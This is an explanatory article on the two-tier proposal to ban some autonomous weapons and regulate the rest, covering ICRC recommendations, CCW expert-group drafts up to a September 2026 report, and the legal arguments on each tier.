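# The two-tier approach to autonomous weapons: prohibiting some and regulating the rest

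## What the proposal is and where it came from

The two-tier approach is a proposal for new international law on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. The first tier would ban the systems that states judge unacceptable, and the second would limit how armed forces design and use the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that acts as guardian of the law of war, set out the best-known version in May 2021. States have since argued over the idea in talks under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty.

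### How an autonomous weapon reaches its target

The Harpy NG, an Israeli munition that attacks enemy radars, is a fairly simple example of an autonomous weapon. Before launch, people choose an area and a target profile, which describes the kind of target they want to hit. The profile can be a shape, a heat pattern or, for the Harpy, a type of radar signal. After launch, the munition can circle for up to nine hours while its sensors scan the area and its software compares the readings with the profile. When a signal matches, the munition dives at the source without anyone approving that particular attack.

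Moyes (2019), in *‘Target profiles’ as a basis for rules relating to autonomy*, calls target profiles a technical necessity for weapons of this sort and defines them as "the set of conditions under which such a system will apply force." The person who launches the weapon therefore knows what kind of thing it will attack, and roughly where. Even when the weapon works as intended, though, that person may not know which object it will hit, or exactly when and where, because that depends on which objects match the profile after launch, and when. A weapon that targets active radars, for example, strikes when a crew switches its radar on.

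*Target Selection by Machines*, from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy, describes how, before launch, people still choose the criteria for a category of targets, construct the profile and set how confident a match must be. On that account, neither identifying nor selecting a target is ever fully automatic.

The user's ignorance matters more with some weapons than with others. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes older systems that fire at incoming projectiles. Their target profiles are simple and fixed, and an operator beside them can watch for changes and switch them off. Newer weapons move about, recognise more complicated targets and sometimes cooperate in swarms, so the operator has a much poorer idea of what might set off an attack.

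### The definition of September 2026

Governments discussed these weapons for a decade without agreeing on what they were. As late as February 2025, the Congressional Research Service (2025), which does research for the US Congress, found no universally accepted definition. On 4 September 2026, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which holds the talks, adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Paragraph 25 contains an agreed description of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS).

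A LAWS is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari, a scholar of international law, quotes the paragraph and analyses it phrase by phrase in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The GGE calls this a characterisation, and sub-paragraph (c) allows states to reach other understandings later.

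Some hours before the adoption, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read out how the group understood the paragraph. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said the test is what a system can do, regardless of its intended purpose or main function. The group had considered proposals to define LAWS by purpose and had not adopted them. On this reading, calling a munition an anti-vehicle weapon doesn't exclude it from the definition if it can also find and kill on its own.

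In den Bosch also dealt with targets that people pick in advance. If an officer spots a particular column of six tanks and sends a weapon after it, the attackers have determined a "specific group of targets" themselves, which by implication takes the weapon outside the definition. If the officer instead sends the weapon to destroy any tank in a valley, people have set only a class of targets and the weapon determines which members of it to attack, so it remains a LAWS. The distinction matters because people write the target profile of every autonomous weapon, and if that counted as choosing the targets, hardly any weapon would meet the definition.

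The chair's statement is the best evidence of what the group meant. It is not adopted text, but no delegation disputed it before the meeting ended.

In the EJIL: Talk! post, Sari questions the words "operating together". Earlier drafts spoke of functionally integrated components, which suggested that a part counted only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. In den Bosch told delegates that the new wording meant the same thing. That is hard to accept for a network in which one sensor finds the target, another node confirms it and a third fires, with the roles changing from one engagement to the next. A sensor that is not itself a weapon might count as part of one because it *could* contribute to a strike, and a state might then have to put it through the legal review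 that the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. Sari thinks it is unclear whether anyone intended this.

### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how the parties to a war may fight, and four of its rules come up constantly in the debate. Distinction requires attackers to direct force at combatants and military objectives, not civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Finally, IHL bans indiscriminate weapons, meaning those that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the law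 requires.

These rules assume that someone knows enough about an attack to judge it. With an autonomous weapon, users have to make much of that judgment before launch, when nobody yet knows the details of the strikes. The ICRC (2026) concludes that users must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with IHL, whoever or whatever triggers them, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. It says they must also allow for the changes they can reasonably foresee. The ICRC argues that they can do this only under tight constraints on the weapon and its surroundings, which is the reasoning behind the second tier.

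Lawyers disagree about how much the existing rules forbid. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2023) points to the phrase "specific military objective". Some think a class of targets can be specific enough, while others read the phrase more narrowly. If a class is enough, a radar-hunting munition meets the requirement fairly easily. If it isn't, many uses of autonomous weapons are already unlawful, and a treaty would partly spell out existing law.

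### How the CCW makes law

The CCW is a framework convention whose bans and limits sit in separate protocols on particular weapons. A state chooses which protocols to join but must join at least two. The convention's full title contains the words "Prohibitions or Restrictions", and the protocols contain both. The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons is a plain ban. The protocol on mines, which states revised in 1996, bans anti-personnel mines that detectors cannot find and sets conditions on the use of others. So a treaty that forbids some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest would have a rough precedent in the mines protocol.

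All 128 parties may take part in the GGE, and the ICRC and civil society groups also attend. The group decides by consensus, so a single party can block a decision. The parties must make a separate consensus decision to open negotiations on a protocol. According to SIPRI, one of the most prominent criticisms of the GGE is that deciding by consensus has let some participants block progress. *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* blames "a small group of highly militarised states" for diluting the group's reports and holding up negotiations.

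The case for consensus is that a treaty without the main military powers would mostly bind countries that don't have the weapons. But states that lost patience have negotiated outside the CCW before, producing the treaties that banned anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008).

### From the first talks to the guiding principles

The CCW's parties agreed in 2013 to take up the subject, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records, and informal meetings of experts began in 2014. At these meetings, a number of states and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups, wanted a total ban on fully autonomous weapons before armies acquired them. They argued that no machine should decide to kill a human being, that nobody might answer for a wrongful killing, and that a total ban is easier to uphold than a set of conditions. Opponents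 of a ban argued that IHL already covered any new weapon and that a ban would be premature. They added that it might even lead to more civilian deaths if the machines turned out to be more accurate than soldiers.

The GGE replaced the informal meetings in 2017. Two years later the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles, which show how little the two camps then shared. Under the principles, IHL applies fully to these weapons, and states should review new weapons for legality, consider the risk of terrorists getting hold of them, and avoid describing the technology as if it were human. The principle that mattered most for later texts was that, as Work (2021) put it in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, "human responsibility" for decisions to use weapons "must be retained". No principle banned a weapon or set a limit that a commander could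 apply. Supporters of a ban could read the principles as a beginning, while opponents could read them as proof that existing law was enough.

### The ICRC's recommendations and the rival drafts

The ICRC took its time. It convened expert meetings in March 2014 and March 2016, the second of which, as ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) records, brought together representatives of 20 states and 14 individual experts. Only on 12 May 2021 did it recommend new law, in three parts:

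1. States should rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.
2. States should rule out autonomous weapons that apply force against persons.
3. States should regulate all remaining autonomous weapons through a combination of limits on targets, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations of use, together with requirements for human supervision.

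The two-tier approach would allow ships to keep automatic missile defences but prohibit drones that target soldiers by their body heat.

It is hard to say who first brought the two-tier approach into the GGE, because states were working on similar schemes at the time. France and Germany submitted an outline in 2021, and in 2022 they and several other European states set out a two-tier approach in a joint paper. They drew the line differently from the ICRC. They would outlaw systems that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other weapons with autonomous functions. Few armies want a weapon that their own commanders cannot control, so this ban would restrict them little, whereas the ICRC's second recommendation would take away weapons they may well want.

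Two groups of states then drafted their positions as legal texts. The first group was largely Latin American and included Argentina, Costa Rica, the Philippines and Sierra Leone. In 2022 it drafted a sixth CCW protocol, which would be binding, and it revised the draft in 2023. The protocol's central test was meaningful human control. States could not develop or use autonomous weapons without such control, and would have duties to maintain it in the weapons they kept.

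In 2023, the United States and allies including Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom responded with their own draft articles. Like the two-tier proposal, these had a part on prohibitions and a part on regulatory measures, but they would not have made any lawful weapon unlawful. The prohibitions covered weapons that IHL already forbids, such as inherently indiscriminate ones, and the measures were ways of complying with existing IHL.

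The GGE's 2023 conclusions, summarised by Digital Watch, had a two-tier outline but were close in substance to the American draft. Under them, states should not deploy systems that cannot comply with IHL and should, where necessary, limit the targets, duration and scope of operations.

### What became of the total ban

Supporters of a total ban on autonomous weapons never quite solved the problem of what to ban. A wide definition would include the missile defences that navies have used for decades, which few campaigners wanted to ban. A narrow definition, confined to "fully autonomous" machines, would let states give up something nobody was building while leaving the weapons in production untouched. The two-tier approach removes this problem because it can use a wide definition without making every weapon that meets it illegal.

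This largely explains why many who had wanted a total ban came to accept the two-tier approach. The campaign now called Stop Killer Robots asks for prohibitions together with positive obligations, such as a duty to keep meaningful human control, across a wide range of systems. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar shift. According to *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), he has called these weapons morally repugnant and asked for their prohibition since 2018. The treaty he proposed in 2023, for completion by 2026, would prohibit systems that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with IHL, and would regulate all other types.

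People who object to machines killing anyone can safely accept the change only if the first tier keeps a ban on attacking people. Those who held out for a total ban feared that the first tier would not include one. Regulating a weapon by treaty also means accepting it, and a government could cite the second tier as permission to use machines that hunt soldiers, as long as it observed the limits on time and area. The American draft articles showed how easily that could happen, because they kept both tiers but prohibited only what was already illegal in the first.

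## The first tier: which weapons would be banned

States have argued over three candidates for the first tier: weapons that cannot comply with IHL, weapons with unpredictable effects, and weapons that attack people. A ban on weapons that cannot comply with IHL would change very little, and even governments that want no new law have accepted it. A ban on weapons that attack people would change much more, but it is almost certainly missing from the elements that the GGE agreed in September 2026.

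### Weapons that cannot comply with IHL

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the chair's draft of 18 December, prohibits the use of LAWS that are "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", "inherently indiscriminate" or "otherwise incapable of being used in compliance with IHL". A separate sentence forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects.

International humanitarian law already prohibits some autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper of December 2025, lists older bans that apply to autonomous weapons as they do to any others, including those on chemical weapons and blinding lasers. Because nerve gas is banned, a drone that sprays it is illegal whether a pilot or a computer flies it.

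A prohibition that only restates existing law appeals to governments that oppose new law. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said shortly before the GGE adopted its report that paragraphs 31 and 32, which contain prohibitions, reflect existing obligations and bind each state only as far as its own obligations go. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, so on this reading it accepted less than most European states did. The delegate also said that the GGE's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. Türkiye could still accept the prohibition because it gave up no weapon that it could lawfully have used before.

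One objection is that such a ban would cover almost no weapons. In 2013 the lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher pointed out that even a weapon that can't tell civilians from soldiers has lawful uses, because some battlefields, such as a remote desert, have no civilians on them. If one lawful use is enough, hardly any weapon is "incapable" of compliance. The ICRC applies a stricter standard, under which a weapon must be capable of lawful use in all the normal or expected circumstances. Under that standard, an army that buys a weapon for fighting in towns could not justify it by showing that it could be used lawfully in a desert. The December wording fits either reading, which gives the government lawyers who review each weapon a lot of discretion.

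The December draft went further in one paragraph, under which states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL, except for small numbers to train with or to develop countermeasures. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, cut that paragraph the day before the GGE finished. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that day's meeting, records his reasons. Some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded to them like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the cut. Without the paragraph, the prohibition mainly covers use, so a state would not breach this part of the text by building and storing a weapon that it may never lawfully fire.

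### Unpredictable weapons

The ICRC would ban weapons whose effects cannot be "sufficiently understood, predicted and explained" because it considers using one "tantamount to blind firing".

A weapon can fail this test because of its design, for instance if neither the legal reviewer nor the operator can tell why its software selects one object over another. Even a well-understood weapon can fail because of how people use it. The ICRC's example is an officer who sends a weapon after enemy military vehicles without knowing what else in the area might trigger it. For a weapon to pass, its users need to know how the sensors work, what the target profile contains, and how the weapon might err or respond to enemy deception. The ICRC compares this with precision-guided bombs. A crew has to know whether a bomb steers by GPS or by laser, because false GPS signals will misdirect one kind and smoke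 will block the other's laser.

The December rolling text has a narrower test. It prohibits the use of LAWS "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as IHL requires in the circumstances of use. This test concerns the weapon's effects and doesn't require anyone to explain how the weapon works. Suppose that engineers cannot explain why a neural network identifies certain ships as warships, but thousands of trials at sea have shown how often it errs and what it mistakes for a warship. A navy could argue that it can anticipate the weapon's effects and limit them by keeping it away from shipping lanes. Under the ICRC's test, the engineers' inability to explain the network would itself count against the weapon.

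The GGE's drafts covered explanation in a separate provision. In the draft report of July 2026, paragraph 32 contained the test of effects, and paragraph 39(c) required LAWS to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argued that the two provisions together put into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks, and asked states to keep both. So the ICRC could accept the narrower prohibition as long as the rules also included a duty to understand the weapon.

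Both tests can fairly be criticised for not specifying how predictable a weapon must be. All weapons sometimes miss or malfunction, and neither the ICRC nor the GGE has proposed a figure. The United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), a transcript of the session on 2 September, shows that delegates were still debating whether to require "adequately" or "sufficiently" predictable systems. Mexico welcomed the language on predictability and explainability. Other delegations objected that these were not agreed terms in IHL and that states interpreted them differently, so in den Bosch added an explanation of what they meant in this context.

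The ICRC's standard is that users can predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". It doubts that a commander could do this with a complex swarm, because people can forecast the swarm's behaviour only as a range of probabilities. A stronger reason for doubt is that a swarm may meet conditions that nobody has tested. Gunners also forecast where their shells will land as a range of probabilities, but they have measured how widely the shells spread around a point they chose. The standard puts no figure on "reasonable", but IHL has always relied on words without figures, such as "excessive" and "feasible". States apply these words, though they often disagree about the result.

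The ICRC would ban weapons that keep learning to recognise targets after launch, concluding that they would "likely be indiscriminate by nature". Suppose a munition carries a machine-learning model for recognising tanks and retrains it in flight. An hour after launch, having adjusted to smoke, camouflage and decoys, the model may identify objects such as tractors as tanks, even though it would have ignored them at the start. The officer who launched the munition approved only the original model. The ICRC also points out that a state must repeat its legal review when learning changes how a weapon selects targets, and no lawyer can do that during a flight.

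The December text would not ban the munition as a type. The munition's users could argue that they had anticipated its effects, perhaps because it would fly for only ten minutes over an empty desert. The GGE on LAWS dealt with relearning in a separate measure, under which states "should" ensure that a system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". If "mission parameters" covers only the area, the time and the type of target, the munition could change how it recognises a tank without changing any of them.

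The September text seems to have kept this arrangement. In den Bosch did not mention paragraph 32 when he listed his last major revisions, and the next day Türkiye included it among the provisions that use the word "must". The test of effects therefore very probably survived, even if its wording changed. When in den Bosch presented the adopted report to a preparatory meeting the following week, he described a separate requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of LAWS in different circumstances. The measure on mission parameters also survived, as paragraph 36(d). Türkiye's delegate said that it leaves room for autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human has already authorised. A manufacturer might argue that learning is also one of these functions.

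### Weapons that attack people

A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would be the largest change to the law. The ICRC proposed it as a new paragraph, 35 *bis*, which would prohibit the development and use of LAWS "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This wording is almost unchanged from the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The ICRC added weapons with a target profile that "otherwise represents one or more persons", so that the ban would also cover a drone that searches for people from the air. The ban would apply to weapons used in this way as well as those designed for it.

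The ICRC's ethical argument, which it has made since 2021, is that such a weapon replaces a human decision to kill someone with sensors and software, which detect the victim only as a warm shape of roughly the right size. One difficulty is that autonomous weapons aimed at objects also kill people whom nobody individually chose. A munition that destroys a radar may kill the crew, but the ICRC's proposal would still allow it because the radar triggers it. The ICRC can point out that existing law often makes the same distinction. States have banned anti-personnel mines, for example, but not anti-vehicle mines, which kill the people inside the vehicle.

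The first practical argument concerns surrender. IHL protects soldiers who are surrendering, wounded or unconscious, and a soldier can go from lawful target to protected person in seconds. There is no single agreed way to surrender. The ICRC notes that Belgium and France take a white flag to mean surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate. A soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands may look much the same to a sensor as one lifting a weapon to fire. Wounded soldiers may lie still, wave incoherently or crawl towards the enemy for help.

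Civilians are harder still to judge. They lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and whether they are doing so can depend on their motives, which a camera can't detect. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If the thief means to sell the weapons for private gain, attacking the thief is unlawful, but if the thief is taking them to the enemy, an attack may be lawful.

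The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of violations, though it does not say that every such use would be illegal. It adds that using weapons that cannot recognise surrender or wounds, especially in swarms, may amount to a denial of quarter, meaning an attack conducted so as to leave no survivors.

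The ICRC's other two practical concerns extend beyond the battlefield. It warns that police and security forces might adopt such weapons once armies have them. Human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a machine that fires on a matching profile could hardly judge whether those conditions are met. States and armed groups might also acquire or modify the weapons and use them for crimes, including terrorism. A treaty would not stop a determined group from fitting its own software to a commercial drone, but it could keep professionally made versions off the market.

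Campaigners sometimes understate the case for keeping these weapons. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued since the 2000s that a machine can hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot, because it has no fear for its survival. Russia said in September 2026 that lethal autonomous weapons systems had big advantages and could reduce harm. The weapons also have a military use when the enemy jams radio links. An operator who has lost the link can't approve an attack, so a drone that needs approval becomes useless when its own side may need it most.

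On surrender, defenders of the weapons can also point out that artillery is lawful, even though a crew firing at a trench ten kilometres away cannot see a raised hand. But the crew chooses where and when to fire, and can ask an observer what is happening there. An autonomous weapon may search for hours and then select a person at close range, where a human soldier would often have seen the raised hand.

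Sentry guns are the best case for an exception. One might guard a fenced and marked strip along a closed border, with a supervisor watching. Civilians would have no reason to be there, the area would be small, and anyone who crossed the fence would have ignored the signs. The ICRC's proposal would ban this gun, although it meets many of the conditions the ICRC sets for other autonomous weapons.

Two replies seem fairly strong. The gun might kill a deserter who walks across the strip to give himself up. States have also tried precautions like fences and warnings before. The 1996 mines protocol relied on fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stayed active, and within two years most states had decided that this was not enough for mines that people set off. A government could also keep the gun if a person had to approve each shot, since it would then no longer be an autonomous weapon.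 People on foot are slow compared with missiles, so the delay would usually matter little. Requiring approval does not help with a jammed drone, where the ban would be a real military disadvantage.

None of this persuaded the GGE. Ray Acheson of the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will reports that, at an online consultation in January 2026, observers asked for a ban on systems that target people (Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). Neither the December rolling text nor the July draft contained such a ban, so the ICRC proposed paragraph 35 *bis* in August.

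The September text almost certainly lacks the ban as well. In den Bosch did not mention it when he went through his revisions on 3 September, or when he summarised the adopted report a week later. Russia, which rejects new prohibitions, and Türkiye, which accepted the text as a reflection of existing obligations, both joined the consensus. They probably would not have done so if the text had outlawed a whole class of weapons. Stop Killer Robots (2026) wants states to take up the ban in treaty negotiations instead.

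### How three weapons would fare

The gap between the ICRC's rules and the September text shows most clearly with particular weapons.

| Weapon | Under the ICRC's rules | Under the September 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that attacks people by their heat signature | Illegal, because people trigger it | Legal as a type; illegal to use where attackers cannot anticipate and limit its effects |
| Munition that relearns its targets in flight | Illegal, because it is unpredictable | Legal as a type, subject to the same test of effects and the measure on mission parameters |
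| Loitering munition that attacks air-defence radars | Legal within strict limits | Legal with human judgement and control |

The heat-seeking drone is the hardest weapon to place under the September text. Using it in a town would plainly be unlawful, because it would find civilians as readily as soldiers. An army could argue that it will find only soldiers over a trench line that civilians left months ago. But the drone may not be able to tell a wounded soldier from one who is fighting, since both are warm. If every possible strike has to be lawful, as the ICRC holds, existing law would already forbid most such missions. A government that reads the law less strictly could approve them, and the September text has no sentence about anti-personnel weapons that would prevent this.

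The radar-hunting munition is legal under both sets of rules because a military radar is a military objective by nature. Its users must still ensure that the target profile excludes civilian radars, such as those at airports, and that a strike will not cause excessive harm to people nearby. If several munitions attack radars as part of one operation against an air-defence system, the ICRC allows commanders to weigh each strike's military advantage in the light of the whole attack. The munition would become illegal under the ICRC's rules if its manufacturer added software that changed the target profile unpredictably in flight.

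### Whether existing law is enough

Russia objects to having a first tier at all. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the September preparatory meeting, records the Russian delegate saying that IHL applies fully to weapons that use artificial intelligence. Russia does not see "any convincing arguments" for preventive restrictions or prohibitions, and would let each state decide the forms of human control. This position is coherent, because an indiscriminate attack with an autonomous weapon is already a violation, and there is no legal reason to take away a useful weapon when an attack with it is lawful.

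The ICRC agrees that IHL applies and that careful legal reviews should already rule out many of these weapons, but it argues that states disagree about what the law requires and each reviews its own weapons. A treaty would give weapon designers and commanders one common answer. Türkiye's statement in September lends some support to this argument, because Türkiye accepted a paragraph while insisting that its obligations may differ from its neighbours'. Austria made much the same point at the preparatory meeting when it warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

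The ICRC also cites two earlier bans. States renounced certain exploding bullets in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 and banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, both before armies had used the weapons in battle. The ICRC counts these among the most successful bans ever made. Full compliance was possible because nobody had come to depend on the weapons. Anti-personnel mines, however, had been in use for decades before the 1997 ban, and some military powers still won't give them up before their rivals do. The ICRC adds that the earlier bans did not cover related weapons, so armies still have lasers and explosive ammunition for use against equipment. The 1868 example is slightly awkward for Moscow because the Russian government proposed that ban after its own army had developed such a bullet.

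The precedents support acting early, but they fit autonomous weapons imperfectly. A blinding laser is a distinct device, and an inspector who found one would know what it was for. A drone that attacks trucks, however, may need only a different target profile to attack people, so a state could give up anti-personnel weapons and still have nearly everything it needed to bring them back.

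## The second tier: limits on all other autonomous weapons

The second tier would cover any autonomous weapon not prohibited under the first. The ICRC's limits would allow fewer outcomes after launch, making it easier for users to judge every possible strike in advance.

The limits concern the type of target, the duration, area, scale and situations of use, and human supervision. They mostly follow existing practice. The ICRC observes in its position paper that armies already use most autonomous weapons only against military objects, in places without civilians, and with an operator watching. Shortly before the ICRC made its recommendations, *Target profiles* (2020), a paper by the British disarmament group Article 36, called for legal obligations to control the time, duration and location of use.

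### What each limit is for

The ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack only military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. IHL also allows attacks on other objects while they contribute to the enemy's military action and their destruction offers a definite advantage. A hill can qualify because of its location, a hotel because troops are staying in it, and a bridge because enemy forces are about to cross it. Any of these can stop being a lawful target within hours.

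The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. Suppose an officer launches a munition at noon with a profile of the bus, the soldiers get off at one o'clock, and the munition finds the bus at two. By then the bus is a civilian object again, whereas a tank would still be a military object. The sensors cannot detect the change because the bus has the same shape and gives off the same heat as before.

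Military objects are also easier to tell apart from civilian ones. A profile of an enemy submarine is unlikely to match a merchant ship, but a profile of utility trucks that soldiers have taken over may well match the trucks of people fleeing the fighting. The limit doesn't prevent every mistake, because some armies use armoured personnel carriers as ambulances, and these look much like the carriers that bring soldiers to the front.

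How much this limit would restrict an army depends on the enemy. Armed groups that travel in pickup trucks own few things that are military objectives by nature, so an army fighting them could hardly use autonomous weapons. It could still attack the trucks with weapons that a person aims, and software is likely to misidentify targets like trucks.

Limits on duration and area reduce the risk that conditions will change before a weapon strikes. An officer may know that a valley is empty at dawn, but that knowledge becomes less reliable the longer the weapon flies and the more ground it covers. Limits on scale restrict the number of strikes, which limits the damage if the officer is wrong.

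The ICRC would also confine these weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. This protects people near a genuine target, who could be harmed even if the target profile were perfect. It is the strictest of the limits because so much fighting takes place in and around towns. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons, one of the ICRC's precedents, deals only with *concentrations* of civilians.

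Finally, people must be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. IHL requires attackers to cancel an attack if they learn that the target is civilian, and they can't do that without a working link to the weapon. Where there is no link, the ICRC would require a mechanism that destroys or neutralises the weapon, and a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its purpose. In 1907, states accepted a similar rule that certain naval mines must become harmless if the user lost control of them.

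The ICRC does not think a self-destruct timer is enough by itself. The rule of precautions may instead require an attacker to use a weapon that lets a person intervene, if this is feasible and would spare civilians. In September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, Singapore pointed out that incoming missiles can arrive within seconds, too quickly for anyone to intervene meaningfully. So supervising an air-defence system probably has to mean watching the airspace and switching the system off when, say, an airliner approaches.

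### An illustrative calculation

An invented example shows how the limits work together. Suppose that an army sends several loitering munitions to hunt air-defence radars along a coast, where some ships and weather stations use similar radars. The expected number of mistaken attacks is roughly

c × A × T × p

where c is the number of similar-looking civilian objects that the munitions meet per square kilometre per hour, A is the area in square kilometres, T is the time in hours, and p is the chance that the software mistakes one of these objects for a target.

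Let c be 0.2 and p be 0.01. If the munitions search 100 square kilometres for 10 hours, they meet 0.2 × 100 × 10 = 200 civilian objects, and the expected number of mistaken attacks is 200 × 0.01 = 2. If the army uses the same software but confines the munitions to 10 square kilometres for one hour, they meet only 2 such objects and the expected number falls to 0.02, or one mistake in every fifty missions. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake falls from about 87% to 2%.

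Limits on area and duration reduce A and T directly. Keeping the munitions away from civilians reduces c. Restricting them to military objectives by nature also reduces c, because fewer civilian objects resemble the target, and usually reduces p. Supervision adds another factor to the calculation. If an operator stops half of the mistaken attacks, the result falls from 2 to 1.

A cap on the number of attacks limits how many can be mistaken. If the army sends three munitions and each destroys itself on impact, there can be no more than three mistaken attacks, whatever the other numbers are. The cap barely changes the average in the short mission, but it matters a great deal if the estimate of p is wrong.

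An army is less likely to know p than any of the other numbers. Engineers can estimate it in trials, and about 300 encounters without an error would make them 95% confident that p is below 0.01 under the conditions of the trial. But in war, the enemy puts out decoys, imitates signals and jams sensors, which is why the ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime. If p were really 0.2, the expected number of mistaken attacks would be 40 for the long mission without a cap and 0.4 for the short one. Mistakes may also come in clusters, since a ship's radar that triggers one munition will probably trigger others with the same software. Tight limits still help when p is unknown, but nobody can show that they are tight enough.

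### From the December draft to the September text

The GGE on LAWS rolling text of December 2025 included a version of every limit except the strict ban on use near civilians. It also restricted the weapons' targets to "military objects", which the ICRC read as military objectives by nature. Some of these provisions were cut by July, and more were cut in the last week of talks. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists several deletions from the final report, including all references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

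| Subject | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement", direct or indirect |
| Type of target | Military objects only | Absent since July; almost certainly not back |
| Duration and area | States should limit both | Probably still among the listed measures |
| Number of engagements | States should limit it | Absent from the chair's draft in the last week; probably not back |
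| Mission parameters | No significant change without human intervention | Doubtful |
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or similar | Probably still among the listed measures |
| Testing | Testing that includes realistic simulations | People must be able to understand the effects; little detail on tests |
| Legal review | New and modified weapons | New weapons; no agreement on modified ones |
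| Accountability | Human responsibility, training, investigations | General measures; little on putting them into practice |

The evidence conflicts on whether the adopted report limits changes to mission parameters. Türkiye's remark about paragraph 36(d), in the United Nations transcript, shows that the measure was still in the text hours before the adoption. The following week, however, France named it among the elements missing from the adopted report, according to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting. Either the GGE cut the measure that evening, or what remained was too weak for France to count. The measure would stop software from expanding a search from 10 square kilometres to 100, and without it the limits on area and time are less effective.

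The loss of detail on testing is also serious, since armies learn p through tests. On 2 September, Mexico had asked for trials that reflect the unpredictability of real combat, according to another United Nations transcript. A state can hardly understand a weapon's effects without testing it, but under the September text it can largely decide how realistic the tests should be.

The wording on legal reviews became firmer but covered less. In the December text, states "should" review new weapons and any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. By September, "should" had become "must" for new weapons, but the United States and France both said afterwards that the review of modified systems needed more work. A software update can change how a drone selects targets, so an army may use a different version from the one its lawyers approved.

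The December text kept responsibility with people, since nobody can transfer it to a machine. It required states to investigate possible violations and said they "should" provide training, instructions and understandable controls. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed the training, instructions and controls because they help users understand their weapons, which it considers essential to meaningful human control. Suppose one of the munitions in the example destroys a weather radar. The commander can blame the engineers who wrote the target profile, and the engineers can blame the commander for sending the munition to that coast. Rules on training and instructions help establish what each ought to have known. The chair's summary of the September text includes measures on responsibility and accountability, but France listed their practical implementation among the gaps.

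### Control and human judgement

The new word order in "control and human judgement" reflects disagreement about what control means. Israel had objected to "human judgement and control" because it could suggest that a person must control the weapon continuously. Pakistan feared that "control" without "human" in front of it would let a state argue that a machine can control itself. The United Kingdom wanted the phrase to allow for controls other than a person acting on the weapon, such as limits in its design. The GGE accepted the new order and explained that human beings exercise control directly or indirectly.

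The ICRC took a position between these camps during the debate. It said that IHL requires people to control a weapon's *effects* in a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. On this view, an officer who confines a munition to a small, empty area for one hour is exercising control, even if nobody can communicate with it after launch.

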